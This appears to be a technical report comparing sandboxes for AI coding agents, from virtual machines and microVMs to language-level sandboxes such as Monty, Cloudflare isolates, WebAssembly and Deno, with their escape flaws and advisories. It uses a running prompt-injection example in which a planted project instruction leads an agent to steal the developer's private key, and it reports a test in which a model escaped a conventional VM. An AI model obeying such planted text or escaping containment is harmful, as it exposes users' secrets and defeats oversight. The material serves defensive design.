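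Cowork uses the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows. The guest has its own Linux kernel, files and list of processes. It can access only two folders on the host, the workspace the user selected and `.claude`. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The guest receives a session token with limited rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access.

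Cowork can share a folder read-only, with full write access, or with write access but no permission to delete. The last option protects against an agent that deletes the wrong files, but code in the guest can still read and overwrite everything in the folder. Changes to a shared folder also persist after the session, so only the rest of the guest is disposable.

Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms and says two would still work if the agent's code gained full administrator rights in the guest, because they operate outside the guest's kernel. These two are probably the hypervisor and vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, since Anthropic credits them with protecting everything outside the workspace. The guest's kernel enforces the other four, so an attacker who controls it could turn them off. Anthropic kept these four simple because the outer layers provide most of the protection.

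Cowork also has a proxy in the guest that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token. Anthropic put it there because its servers can't distinguish a request made by Cowork from one made by any other program. But a check inside the guest is easier to attack than one on the host, and an attacker with full control of the guest might be able to bypass it.

Companies that considered using Cowork raised another problem. Many of them install security software on employees' computers to look for suspicious processes and file activity. The virtual machine's isolation hides the agent's activity from this software, which can detect only a single virtual machine process. It can't inspect the programs inside because the guest's kernel creates them and answers their system calls.

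Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company could also run monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an attacker with administrator rights there could interfere with it. The harness now runs outside the virtual machine, so it can at least record the commands it sends in.

### Docker's reasons for choosing microVMs

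Docker uses microVMs for its agent product, Docker Sandboxes. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) argues that containers suit code that somebody has written and reviewed, which rules out most of what a coding agent installs and runs.

A more specific reason to use virtual machines is that coding agents often need Docker itself, for example to build and test an image. In a container, an agent usually needs privileged mode or access to the host's Docker daemon to do this, and either one largely removes the isolation. Each Docker Sandbox instead has a complete copy of Docker in its own virtual machine. The agent's images and containers are separate from the developer's, and they disappear when she deletes the sandbox.

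The agent also has root access in its virtual machine, so it can install packages and change system settings without asking. The isolation doesn't depend on restricting what the agent can do inside the machine. Access keys stay in the host's keychain, and a proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests.

Docker is arguing for its own product, and the article includes one developer's experience but no test of how well the boundary resists attack. The argument is somewhat more credible because Docker is explaining the limits of the containers that made it famous. Docker also acknowledges the main gap, which is that the sandbox shares the project folder with the host, so altered scripts are as dangerous as they are with a container.

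Prasakis makes the same architectural case for SideKernel, but more cautiously. He considers microVMs stronger than containers, but says that whether they are stronger than macOS's Seatbelt depends on the threat model. According to his survey, the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build all share the host's kernel, while hosted services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use microVMs. The hosted services have more reason to use microVMs, since they run code from many customers who don't trust one another.

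### An escape test and the replies to it

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an August 2026 test in which a conventional virtual machine failed to contain an OpenAI model, while the model did not escape from Firecracker in the time allowed. One test with a time limit can't establish how long Firecracker would contain the model, so the result doesn't show that Firecracker is safe. It also doesn't show that virtual machines are useless.

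Using a smaller monitor is the most direct response, because a guest can't attack a simulated sound card that the monitor doesn't include. But QEMU and Firecracker both normally rely on KVM on Linux, so a flaw in KVM may affect both. A monitor may also have few known flaws because few people have looked for them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws in libkrun, but they also found no academic study of it and no fuzzing (automatic testing with unusual inputs) by its developers, so they treat its safety as unknown. None of the microVM products they compared had both a small monitor and continuous public fuzzing, whereas gVisor does have such fuzzing.

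Fast patching closes known flaws, but operators often receive the fixes late. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of isolation software generally had fixes ready when they disclosed flaws, but products built on that software delivered them less consistently. The default version of Firecracker in E2B's self-hosted sandbox had not changed for 399 days. AWS is stricter with Lambda, replacing the host's whole system image and then checking that every machine has received the update. But no patch exists for a flaw that only the agent has found, and OpenAI's agents have already found many flaws in the Linux kernel.

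Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment each time. Lambda keeps each virtual machine for at most 12 hours. Short sessions give an agent less time to search for a flaw, and a fresh environment removes any foothold it has gained in the guest. These measures help less if a stranger has planted a working exploit in the project, since the exploit might need only seconds to run. An agent could also save its progress in a mounted folder and continue in the next session.

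Separate hardware limits what an attacker gains by escaping the virtual machine. If the virtual machine runs on a computer that holds no personal files or credentials, an attacker who takes over the host still doesn't get the developer's key. Dedicated hardware also protects against attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. Agache and colleagues warn that no single layer can stop all such attacks, and AWS turned off a processor feature on its Firecracker machines partly for this reason.

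Running the agent on separate hardware requires the developer to send her project to another machine, and an attacker there may still be able to reach other computers over the network. But for an agent that might find new flaws in KVM, separate hardware with a restricted network is the best of these defences, because it doesn't require the virtual machine to be perfect. On a laptop, a small, up-to-date virtual machine monitor is a more practical minimum.

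### The running example, with the key inside and outside the guest

The developer's harness runs on her laptop and sends each command to a virtual machine that can access only the project folder. When the agent follows the planted instruction to read her private key, the command fails because the guest has no file at that path. Becoming root or taking over the guest's kernel doesn't help the attacker unless they can also break through KVM or the monitor.

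Now suppose the developer has mounted her home directory, which also contains the key, because the tests need a configuration file from it. When the command tries to read the key, the guest's kernel passes the request to the host, which returns the contents just as it would for the notes file. The attacker doesn't need to escape the virtual machine, because the developer has already given the guest access to the key.

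| Location of the key | Guest's network | Result of the planted command |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the mounted folders | Open | The key is safe unless the code escapes, but the project's files can leak |
| In a mounted folder | Open | The attacker receives the key |
| In a mounted folder | None | The attacker doesn't receive the key directly, but the command can print it, and the harness then sends it to the model's provider |

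A read-only mount doesn't change any of these results. In Prasakis's threat model, too, the boundary with the host protects files that the developer hasn't mounted, while protecting mounted files depends on controlling where the guest can send data.

The developer can avoid the problem by checking that the one configuration file contains no secrets, copying it into the project, and mounting only the project. For stronger isolation, she can give the agent only a copy of the project, as with a container, but stored on the guest's virtual disk, and review its changes before merging them.

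## The case for sandboxes built into a programming language

A language-level sandbox runs code in a language that has no instruction for making a system call. The code can act outside its own memory only through functions that an interpreter or runtime provides, so by default it has little or no ambient authority. Restricted processes, containers and virtual machines instead run programs that can make system calls, and limit what those calls can do.

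Agent developers use four designs: restricted interpreters, isolates inside a JavaScript engine, WebAssembly, and runtimes with permission flags.

### Interpreters that accept only part of Python

Ordinary Python code can import modules that open files and start programs, so some agent frameworks run the code a model writes in their own interpreter, which supports only part of the language.

smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, includes one. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, an early guide, explains that it performs only predefined operations, imports only modules on the user's list and stops after a certain number of operations. Another framework, agex, also checks the code before running it. According to agex's *Security Model*, it parses the whole snippet, rejects dangerous language features, and limits the code to listed attributes, methods and modules.

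Both interpreters are Python programs that run inside the application's process. That process has all the user's rights, and only the interpreter's checks keep the snippet from using them. The checks don't cover code inside a permitted package. In Hugging Face's example, an agent allowed to use an image library could fill the disk by saving thousands of images.

Neither developer recommends its interpreter for hostile code. The early guide described the smolagents interpreter as designed for security but "not watertight", and Hugging Face's *Python code executors* now states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox". agex's developer calls its design a "walled garden" and not a substitute for a virtual machine.

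Monty is a more ambitious design from Pydantic, a company known for its Python data-checking library. Its creator, Samuel Colvin, wrote the interpreter from scratch in Rust, according to Talk Python's *Monty* (2026). Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter has no operations for reading files, opening network connections or starting processes, so it doesn't need to block them. If the code tries to open a file, the interpreter pauses and sends a description of the request to the application, which controls what happens next. The application can also share a folder with the code, but the application still reads and writes the files.

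Monty's Python package runs the interpreter in a separate worker process, which keeps the interpreter out of the harness's memory. The worker starts without the application's environment variables, so it doesn't inherit any access keys stored there. Monty puts no seccomp filter or container around the worker. The process therefore still has the rights of the user's account, though the interpreter gives the code no way to use them. By default, Monty reuses each worker for up to 1,000 sessions. Pydantic advises using a new worker for each session if the users don't trust one another, because a compromised worker could see later sessions.

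### Isolates inside a JavaScript engine

An isolate is an instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, with its own memory. Cloudflare, which hosts other companies' code on its servers, runs many isolates in one process. In March 2026 it opened a public beta of Dynamic Workers, which lets a harness start a new isolate for code that a model has just written (Cloudflare, *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta*, 2026).

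As JavaScript runs, V8 translates it into machine code. If V8 works correctly, that machine code can't read or write memory outside its isolate. JavaScript has no built-in instruction for opening a file or connection, so code can do this only through functions that the surrounding program supplies. Cloudflare's *Security model* sums up this principle as "No API means no access." Cloudflare supplies no functions for reaching the local filesystem.

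Cloudflare also uses seccomp and namespaces to restrict the process that holds the isolates. These restrictions can be stricter than a container's because a container has to load its program from disk after the restrictions take effect, whereas Cloudflare's runtime finishes loading first and then gives up all access to the filesystem. The runtime can't use the network either, and communicates only with other processes on the same machine. One of these, the supervisor, fetches customers' code and settings. Another, a proxy, sends web requests after checking that they don't go to Cloudflare's internal services.

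The main weakness is V8. Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (2026) that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. A Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same machine as the code that started it, and sometimes on the same thread. If the harness started the Worker, memory separation between them depends heavily on V8.

Corry and Gupta, in *Safe in the sandbox* (2025), describe two additional protections. In the first, V8 stores references between JavaScript objects as 32-bit offsets from a base address. Even if an attacker corrupts an offset, the resulting address satisfies

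base ≤ address < base + 2³²

and so stays within a 4-gigabyte region. Cloudflare gives each isolate its own region.

The second protection uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that can deny a thread access to chosen areas of memory. Cloudflare has about 12 keys available and originally gave each isolate one at random. The processor then blocked a stray read into another isolate's memory unless both isolates had the same key. Cloudflare calculated from the number of keys that this would stop 92% of such reads, but did not measure the rate in attacks. It now assigns the keys in rotation, so that isolates close together in memory never share one.

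Cloudflare also reports that it installs V8's security fixes within 24 hours of publication. An operator who runs V8 on her own server would have to arrange most of these protections herself.

### WebAssembly and its system interface

WebAssembly is an instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. A WebAssembly program is called a module. A runtime first checks the whole module, for example to make sure every function call has arguments of the right type, and then typically translates it into machine code.

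A module's memory is a block of bytes numbered from zero. If the block has *n* bytes, the module may read or write *k* bytes at position *a* only if

a + k ≤ n.

The runtime keeps a module inside its block of memory either by checking each address against the block's limits or by leaving unusable memory after the block, where the processor stops any access. According to shayon.dev, the module also can't reach the call stack, which records where each function should return.

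To do anything outside its memory, a module has to call functions that the host program supplies. The module lists these functions as its imports. If the host supplies no function for reading files, the module can't read files.

Ordinary programs rely on things like files and a clock, which the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) provides through a standard set of imports. WASI's functions resemble system calls, but the runtime carries them out. In WASI's usual form, a program can open files only inside folders that the host has given it. If a request is permitted, the runtime makes the real system call, so its process needs the operating-system rights to do so.

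Most agents write Python or JavaScript rather than WebAssembly. The Pyodide project has compiled the whole Python interpreter to WebAssembly, so an agent can use nearly all of Python inside the module. DSPy, a framework for programs that use language models, runs Pyodide inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own restrictions. The code cannot access the host's files, network or environment variables unless the developer permits it. Sandboxes can also be stacked by running Monty as a WebAssembly module, as Willison (2026) describes in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

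### Deno's permission flags

Deno uses V8 too, but developers normally run it on their own machines with the full rights of their account. They state a program's permissions when they start it:

```
deno run --allow-read=./project --allow-net=example.com main.ts
```

When the script tries to read a file, Deno compares the path with the permitted folders before making the system call. If the path is outside them, the script gets an error, or Deno prompts the user for permission in the terminal. Deno checks permissions each time the script performs a sensitive operation.

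Deno's *Security and permissions* describes two important gaps in these checks. Deno loads modules named directly in a script's import statements without checking permissions, even if it has to download them, so a script written by an agent can cause downloads before any flag applies. Also, all code on one thread has the same permissions, so an imported package can do whatever the script can. A developer can reduce the second problem by moving untrusted code to a separate thread with fewer permissions.

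For untrusted code, Deno recommends adding operating-system restrictions and a virtual machine or similar sandbox, since Deno's own process enforces the flags.

| Design | What it checks | When | Process with the operating-system rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents and agex | Operations, imports and names | During the run; agex also checks syntax beforehand | The application |
| Monty | Supported syntax and requests to the application | When it compiles the code and at each request | The application; the worker also has the account's rights |
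| Cloudflare's isolates | Memory access and use of supplied functions | As V8 compiles and runs the code | The supervisor and proxy |
| WebAssembly | Types, imports and memory bounds | Types and imports before the run, bounds during it | The runtime |
| Deno | Paths, hosts and other arguments of sensitive functions | At each operation, but not when first loading modules | Deno |

### One snippet with two permitted functions

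Suppose an agent has to add up how long a project's failing tests take. The harness supplies two functions. `failing_count()` returns the number of failing tests, and `run_time(i)` returns the duration of test *i* in seconds. The model writes this Python:

```
total = 0
for i in range(failing_count()):
    total = total + run_time(i)
total
```

The harness passes it to Monty along with the two functions:

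```
session.feed_run(code, external_lookup={
    'failing_count': failing_count,
    'run_time': run_time,
})
```

1. Monty's worker compiles the snippet and starts running it.
2. The snippet doesn't define `failing_count`, so the interpreter pauses and the harness looks up the name in its list of two functions.
3. The harness runs the real function in its own process, with its own rights, and returns a number, such as 3.
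4. The interpreter continues, and the harness runs `run_time` three times in the same way.
5. The worker returns the total.

If the model adds a call to `delete_test`, the harness finds no function with that name and the snippet fails with an error. Opening a file also fails, because the harness hasn't shared any folders. But Monty looks up each name only when the snippet reaches it, so any earlier calls to permitted functions will already have run.

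A WebAssembly version of the snippet starts with its imports:

```
(module
  (import "host" "failing_count" (func $failing_count (result i32)))
  (import "host" "run_time" (func $run_time (param i32) (result i32)))
  (func (export "total") (result i32)
    ... a loop that calls $run_time and adds the results ...))
```

`i32` means a 32-bit whole number. The runtime matches the module's imports with the harness's functions before the module starts. If the module also imports `delete_test`, the match fails and none of its code runs. A running module calls each function by its position in the module's own list, and the two imports are the only outside functions in that list.

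Basic WebAssembly functions exchange only numbers, so to pass a test's name, the module would put the text in its memory and give the harness the text's position and length. The harness would need code to check that range before reading it, and that code would add a little to the trusted computing base.

### The advocates' case

Demand for these sandboxes comes partly from a change in how agents use tools. An agent that searches a hundred files through ordinary tool calls may need a hundred exchanges with the model. Pai and Reznykova, in *Project Think* (2026), argue that the model should instead write one short program that searches them all. Varda and colleagues report that replacing a set of tools with a programming interface reduced the text the model had to process by 81%. Intermediate results also stay in the sandbox, so less of the user's data reaches the model's provider.

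Such programs are short and numerous, which suits isolates. According to Varda and colleagues, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container needs hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. An operator can therefore use a new isolate for each snippet and discard it afterwards. Because containers start more slowly, operators may be tempted to reuse one for several tasks instead of discarding it after each.

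Cloudflare's larger argument is that containers are too expensive for running agents at scale. Pai and Reznykova estimate that if a hundred million office workers each had an agent, tens of millions of sessions might run at once. The estimate is speculative and supports a product that Cloudflare sells, although Cloudflare also sells containers for agents.

The strongest security argument is that a harness can set permissions for each function. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a chat room has functions for reading its history, subscribing to new messages and posting. An agent given only the reading function can summarise the discussion but can't post. File rules and a list of permitted hosts can't make this distinction, because reading and posting may use the same server.

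Varda and colleagues find it easier to write a function that can do only the permitted action than a proxy that inspects every request to the chat server. They point out that the proxy would have to interpret each request fully, including all the headers and parameters that might affect its meaning. The function can also hold the chat server's password, so the agent's code never receives it.

Monty applies the same idea to objects in a program. In Pydantic's example, an agent can see a bank account's owner and balance and withdraw money, but it can't close the account.

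Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's tools to system calls. By this analogy, the developer writes a new system-call table for each task. The table in the example above has only two entries, and the developer can read the code behind both in a few minutes.

A short list of functions doesn't help if the functions are too broad. Pydantic warns that a function that reads any path it receives gives the agent unrestricted access to files. One version of the hotel tools that Baig and colleagues tested leaked records for this reason. *Autonomous AI Agents*, a review of smolagents by the security firm NCC Group, recommends limiting generated Python to tasks such as logic, maths and tool calls, and putting each outside service behind a tool with its own constraints.

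Another advantage of WebAssembly is that its specification defines precisely what each instruction does, so researchers can prove properties of the software that runs it. In 2022, a team at Carnegie Mellon University published vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces stays inside the sandbox. With such a proof, an operator has to take much less of the compiler on trust. The proof doesn't cover the functions that the host supplies, and most widely used runtimes have no comparable proof for their whole compiler.

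For the other designs, confidence has to come from testing. For years, Google has paid people who find ways out of V8 and has run automated searches for its bugs. Monty is much newer. Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine a release in May and found that its limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised. Pydantic also pays for reports of escapes, and it labelled the November release, Monty 1.7.0, ready for production. This record is encouraging but short for a program meant to contain hostile code.

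### What these sandboxes cannot run

A coding agent that has to fix a failing test usually needs a shell, Git, a package manager and the project's own test program. Many of these are native programs, which consist of machine code for the computer's processor and make system calls directly. A restricted interpreter can't run them. WebAssembly can run only versions compiled for it, and even then a program that starts other processes often won't work.

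Cloudflare accepts this limit. Pai and Reznykova describe a ladder of environments that an agent can climb as its task requires:

| Tier | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Functions for searching and editing stored files |
| 1 | An isolate for JavaScript, with no network access |
| 2 | Packages from npm, JavaScript's main package registry |
| 3 | A web browser |
| 4 | A full sandbox with compilers, Git and test programs |

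The examples for the top tier include downloading a project with Git and running its tests, which are basic steps for a coding agent. In Prasakis's survey of agent sandboxes, the two that relied on language runtimes also lacked the interactive shell that agents like Claude Code and Codex need.

Packages are a partial exception. At tier 2, Cloudflare downloads a package and combines it with the agent's code before the isolate starts, but its isolates don't accept native code. Pyodide supports NumPy and pandas, two popular Python libraries with native components, because developers have compiled them to WebAssembly. A project that needs a less common library may have to wait for someone to compile it. Monty's interpreter can't install packages. Pydantic's *Worker execution* offers installation only with a worker that runs standard Python, which has none of Monty's protections and needs a container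 or virtual machine around it.

If a developer allows Deno to start a shell, the shell and everything it runs are outside Deno's restrictions. Native libraries, if allowed, can also make system calls without going through Deno's checks. Deno advises treating either permission as equivalent to allowing everything, so its permission flags give little protection when an agent needs an unrestricted shell.

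Advocates reply that most agents aren't coding agents. In the 2026 Pydantic talk *Agents need a sandbox not a desert*, Colvin argues that many agents need only enough computing power to call tools and process the results. That is plausible for an agent that answers questions about a company's sales, for example. But Pydantic's *Logfire sandboxes* (2026) describes running standard Python with any package the developer chooses, so the company evidently sees a need for larger environments too.

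A coding agent can still do part of its work in a language-level sandbox. Cloudflare's file library lets a code snippet search a project and plan several edits, then applies them together and reverses them all if one fails. The agent would need the full sandbox only to install packages and run the tests. That sandbox still has to confine any hostile code in the project, so the developer can't weaken it just because the agent uses it less.

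## Whether a language-level sandbox can stop system calls

A language-level sandbox restricts a script, but the kernel checks each system call against the rights of the whole process. The kernel has no information about which script the process was running or what the language forbids. Critics therefore object that any code in the process that acts outside the language's rules can make every system call the kernel allows the process.

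Advocates accept this description of the kernel but disagree with critics about how often code escapes the rules and how many rights the process needs.

### The path from script to system call

Suppose the harness runs the model's Python in a restricted interpreter inside its own process, as smolagents does. The harness has supplied a function called `read_notes`, which returns the text of the project's notes file. When a snippet calls it:

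1. The interpreter checks that `read_notes` is on the list of permitted functions.
2. It calls the function, which is ordinary Python code in the harness and can use the whole language.
3. The function tells Python to open the file, and Python's machine code executes the instruction for the `openat` system call.
4. The kernel checks the request against the rights of the process's account and any seccomp filter or Landlock rules on the process, then opens the file.

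The language's rules apply only at step 1. If hostile code reaches Python's ordinary functions by another route, or executes a system-call instruction itself, the kernel receives a request that looks just like one from the harness.

Let S be everything a script can do under the language's rules, including through supplied functions. Let P be everything the kernel permits the runtime's process to do. While the rules hold, hostile code can do only what is in S. If it gets outside them, it can do anything in

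S ∪ P.

In this example, S includes reading one file, while P includes everything the developer's account can do, such as reading her private key and connecting to any address. The sandbox has made S very small without changing P.

### Four causes of failure

An object that the harness passes into the sandbox may expose unrestricted functions, because objects in Python and JavaScript hold references to other objects. A test result, for example, has a class, and the class may come from a module that can also open files. A sandbox written in the same language has to block every such chain of references. agex does this partly by replacing Python's `type` function with one that returns a placeholder instead of the real class.

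This problem mainly affects interpreters that share a process with the application, like those of smolagents and agex. Monty's worker exchanges data with the application across a process boundary, and basic WebAssembly functions exchange only numbers, so neither gives the script a reference to follow. Isolates have separate memory, but the library that connects them to the application can reintroduce the problem. One such library is isolated-vm, for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an attacker who obtains one of the library's own objects can usually take complete control of the process. Deno checks permissions between the JavaScript and the operating system, so a script there gains little by reaching another JavaScript function.

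Native extensions can also let code bypass a language-level sandbox. Many Python and JavaScript packages include machine code, which can make system calls without going through the interpreter's checks. Even if a package isn't malicious, a script may be able to exploit a bug in it by choosing the right input. Restricted interpreters are vulnerable if the developer permits such a package, and Deno is vulnerable if the developer permits native libraries. Cloudflare's isolates avoid the problem by refusing native code. In Pyodide, a bug in a library compiled to WebAssembly should corrupt only the module's own memory.

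Runtimes also contain their own native code. eSecurity Planet's *Node2Shell RCE in Node.js* (2026) describes a flaw in Node.js's data decompression that could let an attacker run code in applications.

The interpreter or compiler may also have a memory error. For instance, if a WebAssembly compiler produces the wrong machine code for a memory access, the module could read or change the runtime's memory. Corry and Gupta explain that many V8 flaws first let attackers corrupt objects in V8's memory, which they then use to reach other parts of the process. All four designs have this weakness. Rust reduces the risk in Monty and in Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, but Rust doesn't check the machine code that Wasmtime's compiler produces.

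Finally, a supplied function may do more than its author intended. If `read_notes` accepted any path, a script could use it to read the private key without breaking any of the language's rules. Then S is too large from the start. NCC Group advises against adding to the modules that smolagents permits because this can lead to serious vulnerabilities. Each added module brings functions that the developer probably hasn't reviewed.

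| Cause | Restricted interpreters | Isolates | WebAssembly | Deno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that leads back to unrestricted functions | smolagents and agex, but not Monty | If the application leaks a privileged object | Not with basic functions | Little effect |
| Native extension | If the developer permits one | Not at Cloudflare | Not if compiled to WebAssembly | If the developer permits native libraries |
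| Memory error in the interpreter or compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied function that does too much | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including through broad permissions |

### The record of earlier sandboxes

Victor Stinner, a Python developer, spent three years on pysandbox, which ran untrusted code in standard Python and hid the dangerous functions. The first vulnerability appeared three months after the June 2010 release of version 1.0, and others followed. In a security challenge in 2013, participants found two more in less than a day. Stinner then gave up the project, calling it "broken by design" in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013).

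Stinner's main reason was the amount of code that had to be correct. Two directories of Python's source code held more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug was enough to let code escape the sandbox. It especially struck him that a function with no obvious connection to files could reveal their contents. The fixes also made the sandbox hard to use. For example, scripts could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, which is a basic operation in Python. Stinner considered pysandbox impractical for anything beyond simple arithmetic.

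He concluded that developers should put the whole Python process in an external sandbox, such as one based on seccomp. The project's page now advises users to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" (pysandbox). In the same discussion, Coghlan (2013) wrote that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were platform-level ones, such as SELinux and Linux containers.

Fijalkowski (2013) replied that the sandbox in PyPy, another implementation of Python, did work. But this is weak evidence against Stinner's conclusion, because Stinner described PyPy's design as similar to seccomp, so it was closer to the external sandbox he recommended than to pysandbox.

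The JavaScript runtime Node.js includes a module called `node:vm`, which resembles a sandbox because it runs code with its own set of global variables. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* states that the module "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it.

The open-source library vm2 was meant to provide a secure sandbox on top of `node:vm`. It places intermediary objects between the script and the application and checks every interaction that passes through them. According to Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023), vm2 had eight security advisories in about a year, almost all of them for sandbox escapes. Its maintainer, Patrik Simek, then ended the project and recommended moving to isolated-vm. The notice on the package's download page warned that vm2 had critical security issues and was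 unsuitable for production.

Development of vm2 resumed in October 2025, and heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported another critical escape in January 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has four entries for 2023, none for 2024 or 2025, and 45 for 2026, probably because few people were reporting flaws while the project was abandoned. Some of the 45 flaws only leak data or crash the application. But at least seven entries describe ways around an earlier fix, which supports Stinner's view that patching individual escape routes doesn't solve the problem.

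vm2's maintainers now say that people will probably find new escapes and that it should not be anyone's only defence. For stronger isolation they suggest separate processes, containers and virtual machines, as well as two language-level options, isolated-vm and Cloudflare Workers, which both rely on V8 isolates. Isolates avoid vm2's central difficulty because the script and the application have separate memory.

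In Java 1.0, the Security Manager confined applets, which were programs that a web browser downloaded and ran. Before performing an operation such as opening a file, Java's library code called the Security Manager to check whether the operation was allowed. This was manageable when the library had only eight packages. According to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the library later grew to include hundreds of permission checks, and every new feature had to work correctly with them. Some permissions also allowed operations that were safe individually but unsafe in combination.

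Java's Security Manager was originally meant for applets, which browsers had stopped running. Few developers used it to protect other programs, because they had to grant every permission an application and its libraries needed, and the checks were often unacceptably slow. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley expected that disabling it would not affect the vast majority of applications.

Nobody can turn on the Security Manager in version 24 or later of the Java Development Kit. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* suggests using containers, hypervisors or operating-system features such as seccomp instead. It attributes the change mostly to maintenance cost and lack of use, though critics of language-level sandboxes sometimes treat it as a defeat for the whole approach. The Java case shows how hard it is to maintain permission checks throughout a large library, but it is weaker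 evidence of how often attackers get past them.

### Recent advisories for agent frameworks

Developers of agent frameworks have met some of the same problems. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) and PT Security's *Hugging Face · Smolagents · CVE-2026-4963* describe three flaws in smolagents:

| Advisory | Part of smolagents | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | Local interpreter | Inadequate restrictions on permitted modules and functions | An attacker's code can run on the host |
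| CVE-2025-14931 | Remote executor | Unsafe loading of Pickle data | An attacker's code can run on the affected installation |
| CVE-2026-4963 | Local interpreter, development version | Code injection through the interpreter's handling of Python | An attacker's code can run |

Both flaws in the local interpreter follow the same pattern as those in pysandbox and vm2, where the sandbox's developers have to anticipate every dangerous use of a rich language. After adding more checks in 2025, Hugging Face still warned that local execution was "NEVER 100% safe" and recommended a Docker or E2B sandbox for production. When PT Security described the 2026 flaw, it knew of no fixed version.

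The flaw in the remote executor came from the way data passes between the harness and the separate environment that runs the agent's code. Pickle is as dangerous here as it is in model files. smolagents now uses JSON, a data-only format, by default, and Hugging Face advises allowing Pickle only if the developer fully trusts the execution environment. An operator who moves the interpreter into a container should therefore also check how results are returned to the harness.

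These three advisories confirm that the danger is practical, and that Hugging Face is right not to call its local interpreter a security sandbox. They can't show how often such interpreters fail, or whether smolagents is less secure than its competitors, since a popular library attracts more researchers looking for flaws.

### Why WebAssembly is harder to escape

pysandbox and vm2 started with a full language and tried to remove its dangerous parts. WebAssembly has no system-call instruction to remove. As shayon.dev explains, an escape therefore requires a flaw in the runtime itself. Without one, an attacker has to rely on a supplied function that does too much.

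This is an advantage because the developer doesn't have to search Python or JavaScript for every unexpected connection between two objects. But the runtime still has to work correctly, and the record for 2026 is mixed.

In October, Wasmtime's maintainers disclosed two compiler flaws that could let a malicious module escape the sandbox, one of them only on ARM64 processors. They rated each flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity but reported no attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). They released fixes for the four supported lines at about the same time, but users of older lines had to move to a newer one to get them.

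Wasmtime also had an ARM64 escape in April, which RustSec's *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift* rated critical. That flaw affected only modules with 64-bit memories, and JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* reports that the runtime's default protections against Spectre, a class of attacks on processors, blocked it. Operators who had installed the April fix still needed another for October's ARM64 flaw.

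The April flaw was one of many. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the project's developers found a significant set of vulnerabilities in three weeks using tools based on language models. The maintainers fixed those flaws, so current versions should be safer. But attackers can use similar tools, and operators who update slowly give them more time to exploit the flaws.

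An agent's operator can also reduce the risk by controlling what the runtime compiles. Both October flaws require a module that the attacker controls. If the agent writes Python for an interpreter already compiled to WebAssembly, the module is a fixed file and the agent supplies only the script. An attacker would then have to trigger the compiler bug through the interpreter, which is probably much harder than writing a hostile module. This protection is lost if the agent can compile and load its own modules.

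### A second boundary around the runtime

The strongest reply to the objection is that the process's own rights can be reduced. Browsers such as Chrome do this for JavaScript on web pages. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, restricts the script, and the operating system restricts the process that contains V8. A script that escapes V8 still can't freely open the user's files.

Cloudflare's engineers write that isolates should be enough "if V8 is working as intended", but they add overlapping layers of security in case it isn't. The runtime's process has no access to the filesystem or network, so an attacker who escapes V8 can't use that process to open files or connect directly to another server.

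That second boundary doesn't separate the isolates in one process from each other. Cloudflare reduces this risk by running several copies of the runtime on each machine and grouping customers by how much it trusts them. For example, a customer on the free plan never shares a process with an Enterprise customer. An operator with only a few agents could give each its own process.

An early example shows how much the outer boundary matters. In 2010, Stinner took an hour to find seven vulnerabilities in what he thought was the Python sandbox of Google App Engine, a service that ran customers' programs. Google replied that the code only imitated the real sandbox, which the operating system provided, so that developers could test their programs (Stinner, 2010, *Challenge*). The flaws were therefore weak evidence about the security of Google's servers.

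The two boundaries also complement each other, because seccomp is much more useful around a small interpreter than around an ordinary Python process that runs tests. A filter around a test suite has to permit `openat`, so it can't protect the private key. A small interpreter can finish loading before the filter is applied and send later requests to the harness, so its filter can block `openat` altogether.

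### The running example in two processes

The developer's harness starts a language runtime in a separate process on her laptop. The harness gives the runtime one function, `read_project_file(name)`, which accepts only the names of files in the project. The harness runs this function in its own process and returns the file's text. As before, a project file contains the planted instruction to steal her private key.

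The model follows the instruction and writes a snippet that tries to open the key. The language has no function for opening arbitrary files, so the snippet fails whether or not the process has a seccomp filter.

If the planted text also includes a program that exploits a flaw in the runtime, the program can escape the language's rules. In an ordinary process, it is then no longer limited to the short list of supplied functions and makes the `openat` call itself. The kernel opens the key file because the developer's account is allowed to read it. The program then connects to the attacker's server and sends the key.

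In the second arrangement, the harness starts the runtime like this:

```
start the runtime and load its libraries
open a channel to the harness
close every other file and connection
install a seccomp filter:
    allow read and write on the channel
    allow the calls needed for memory and for exiting
    otherwise return "operation not permitted"
receive the snippet and run it
```

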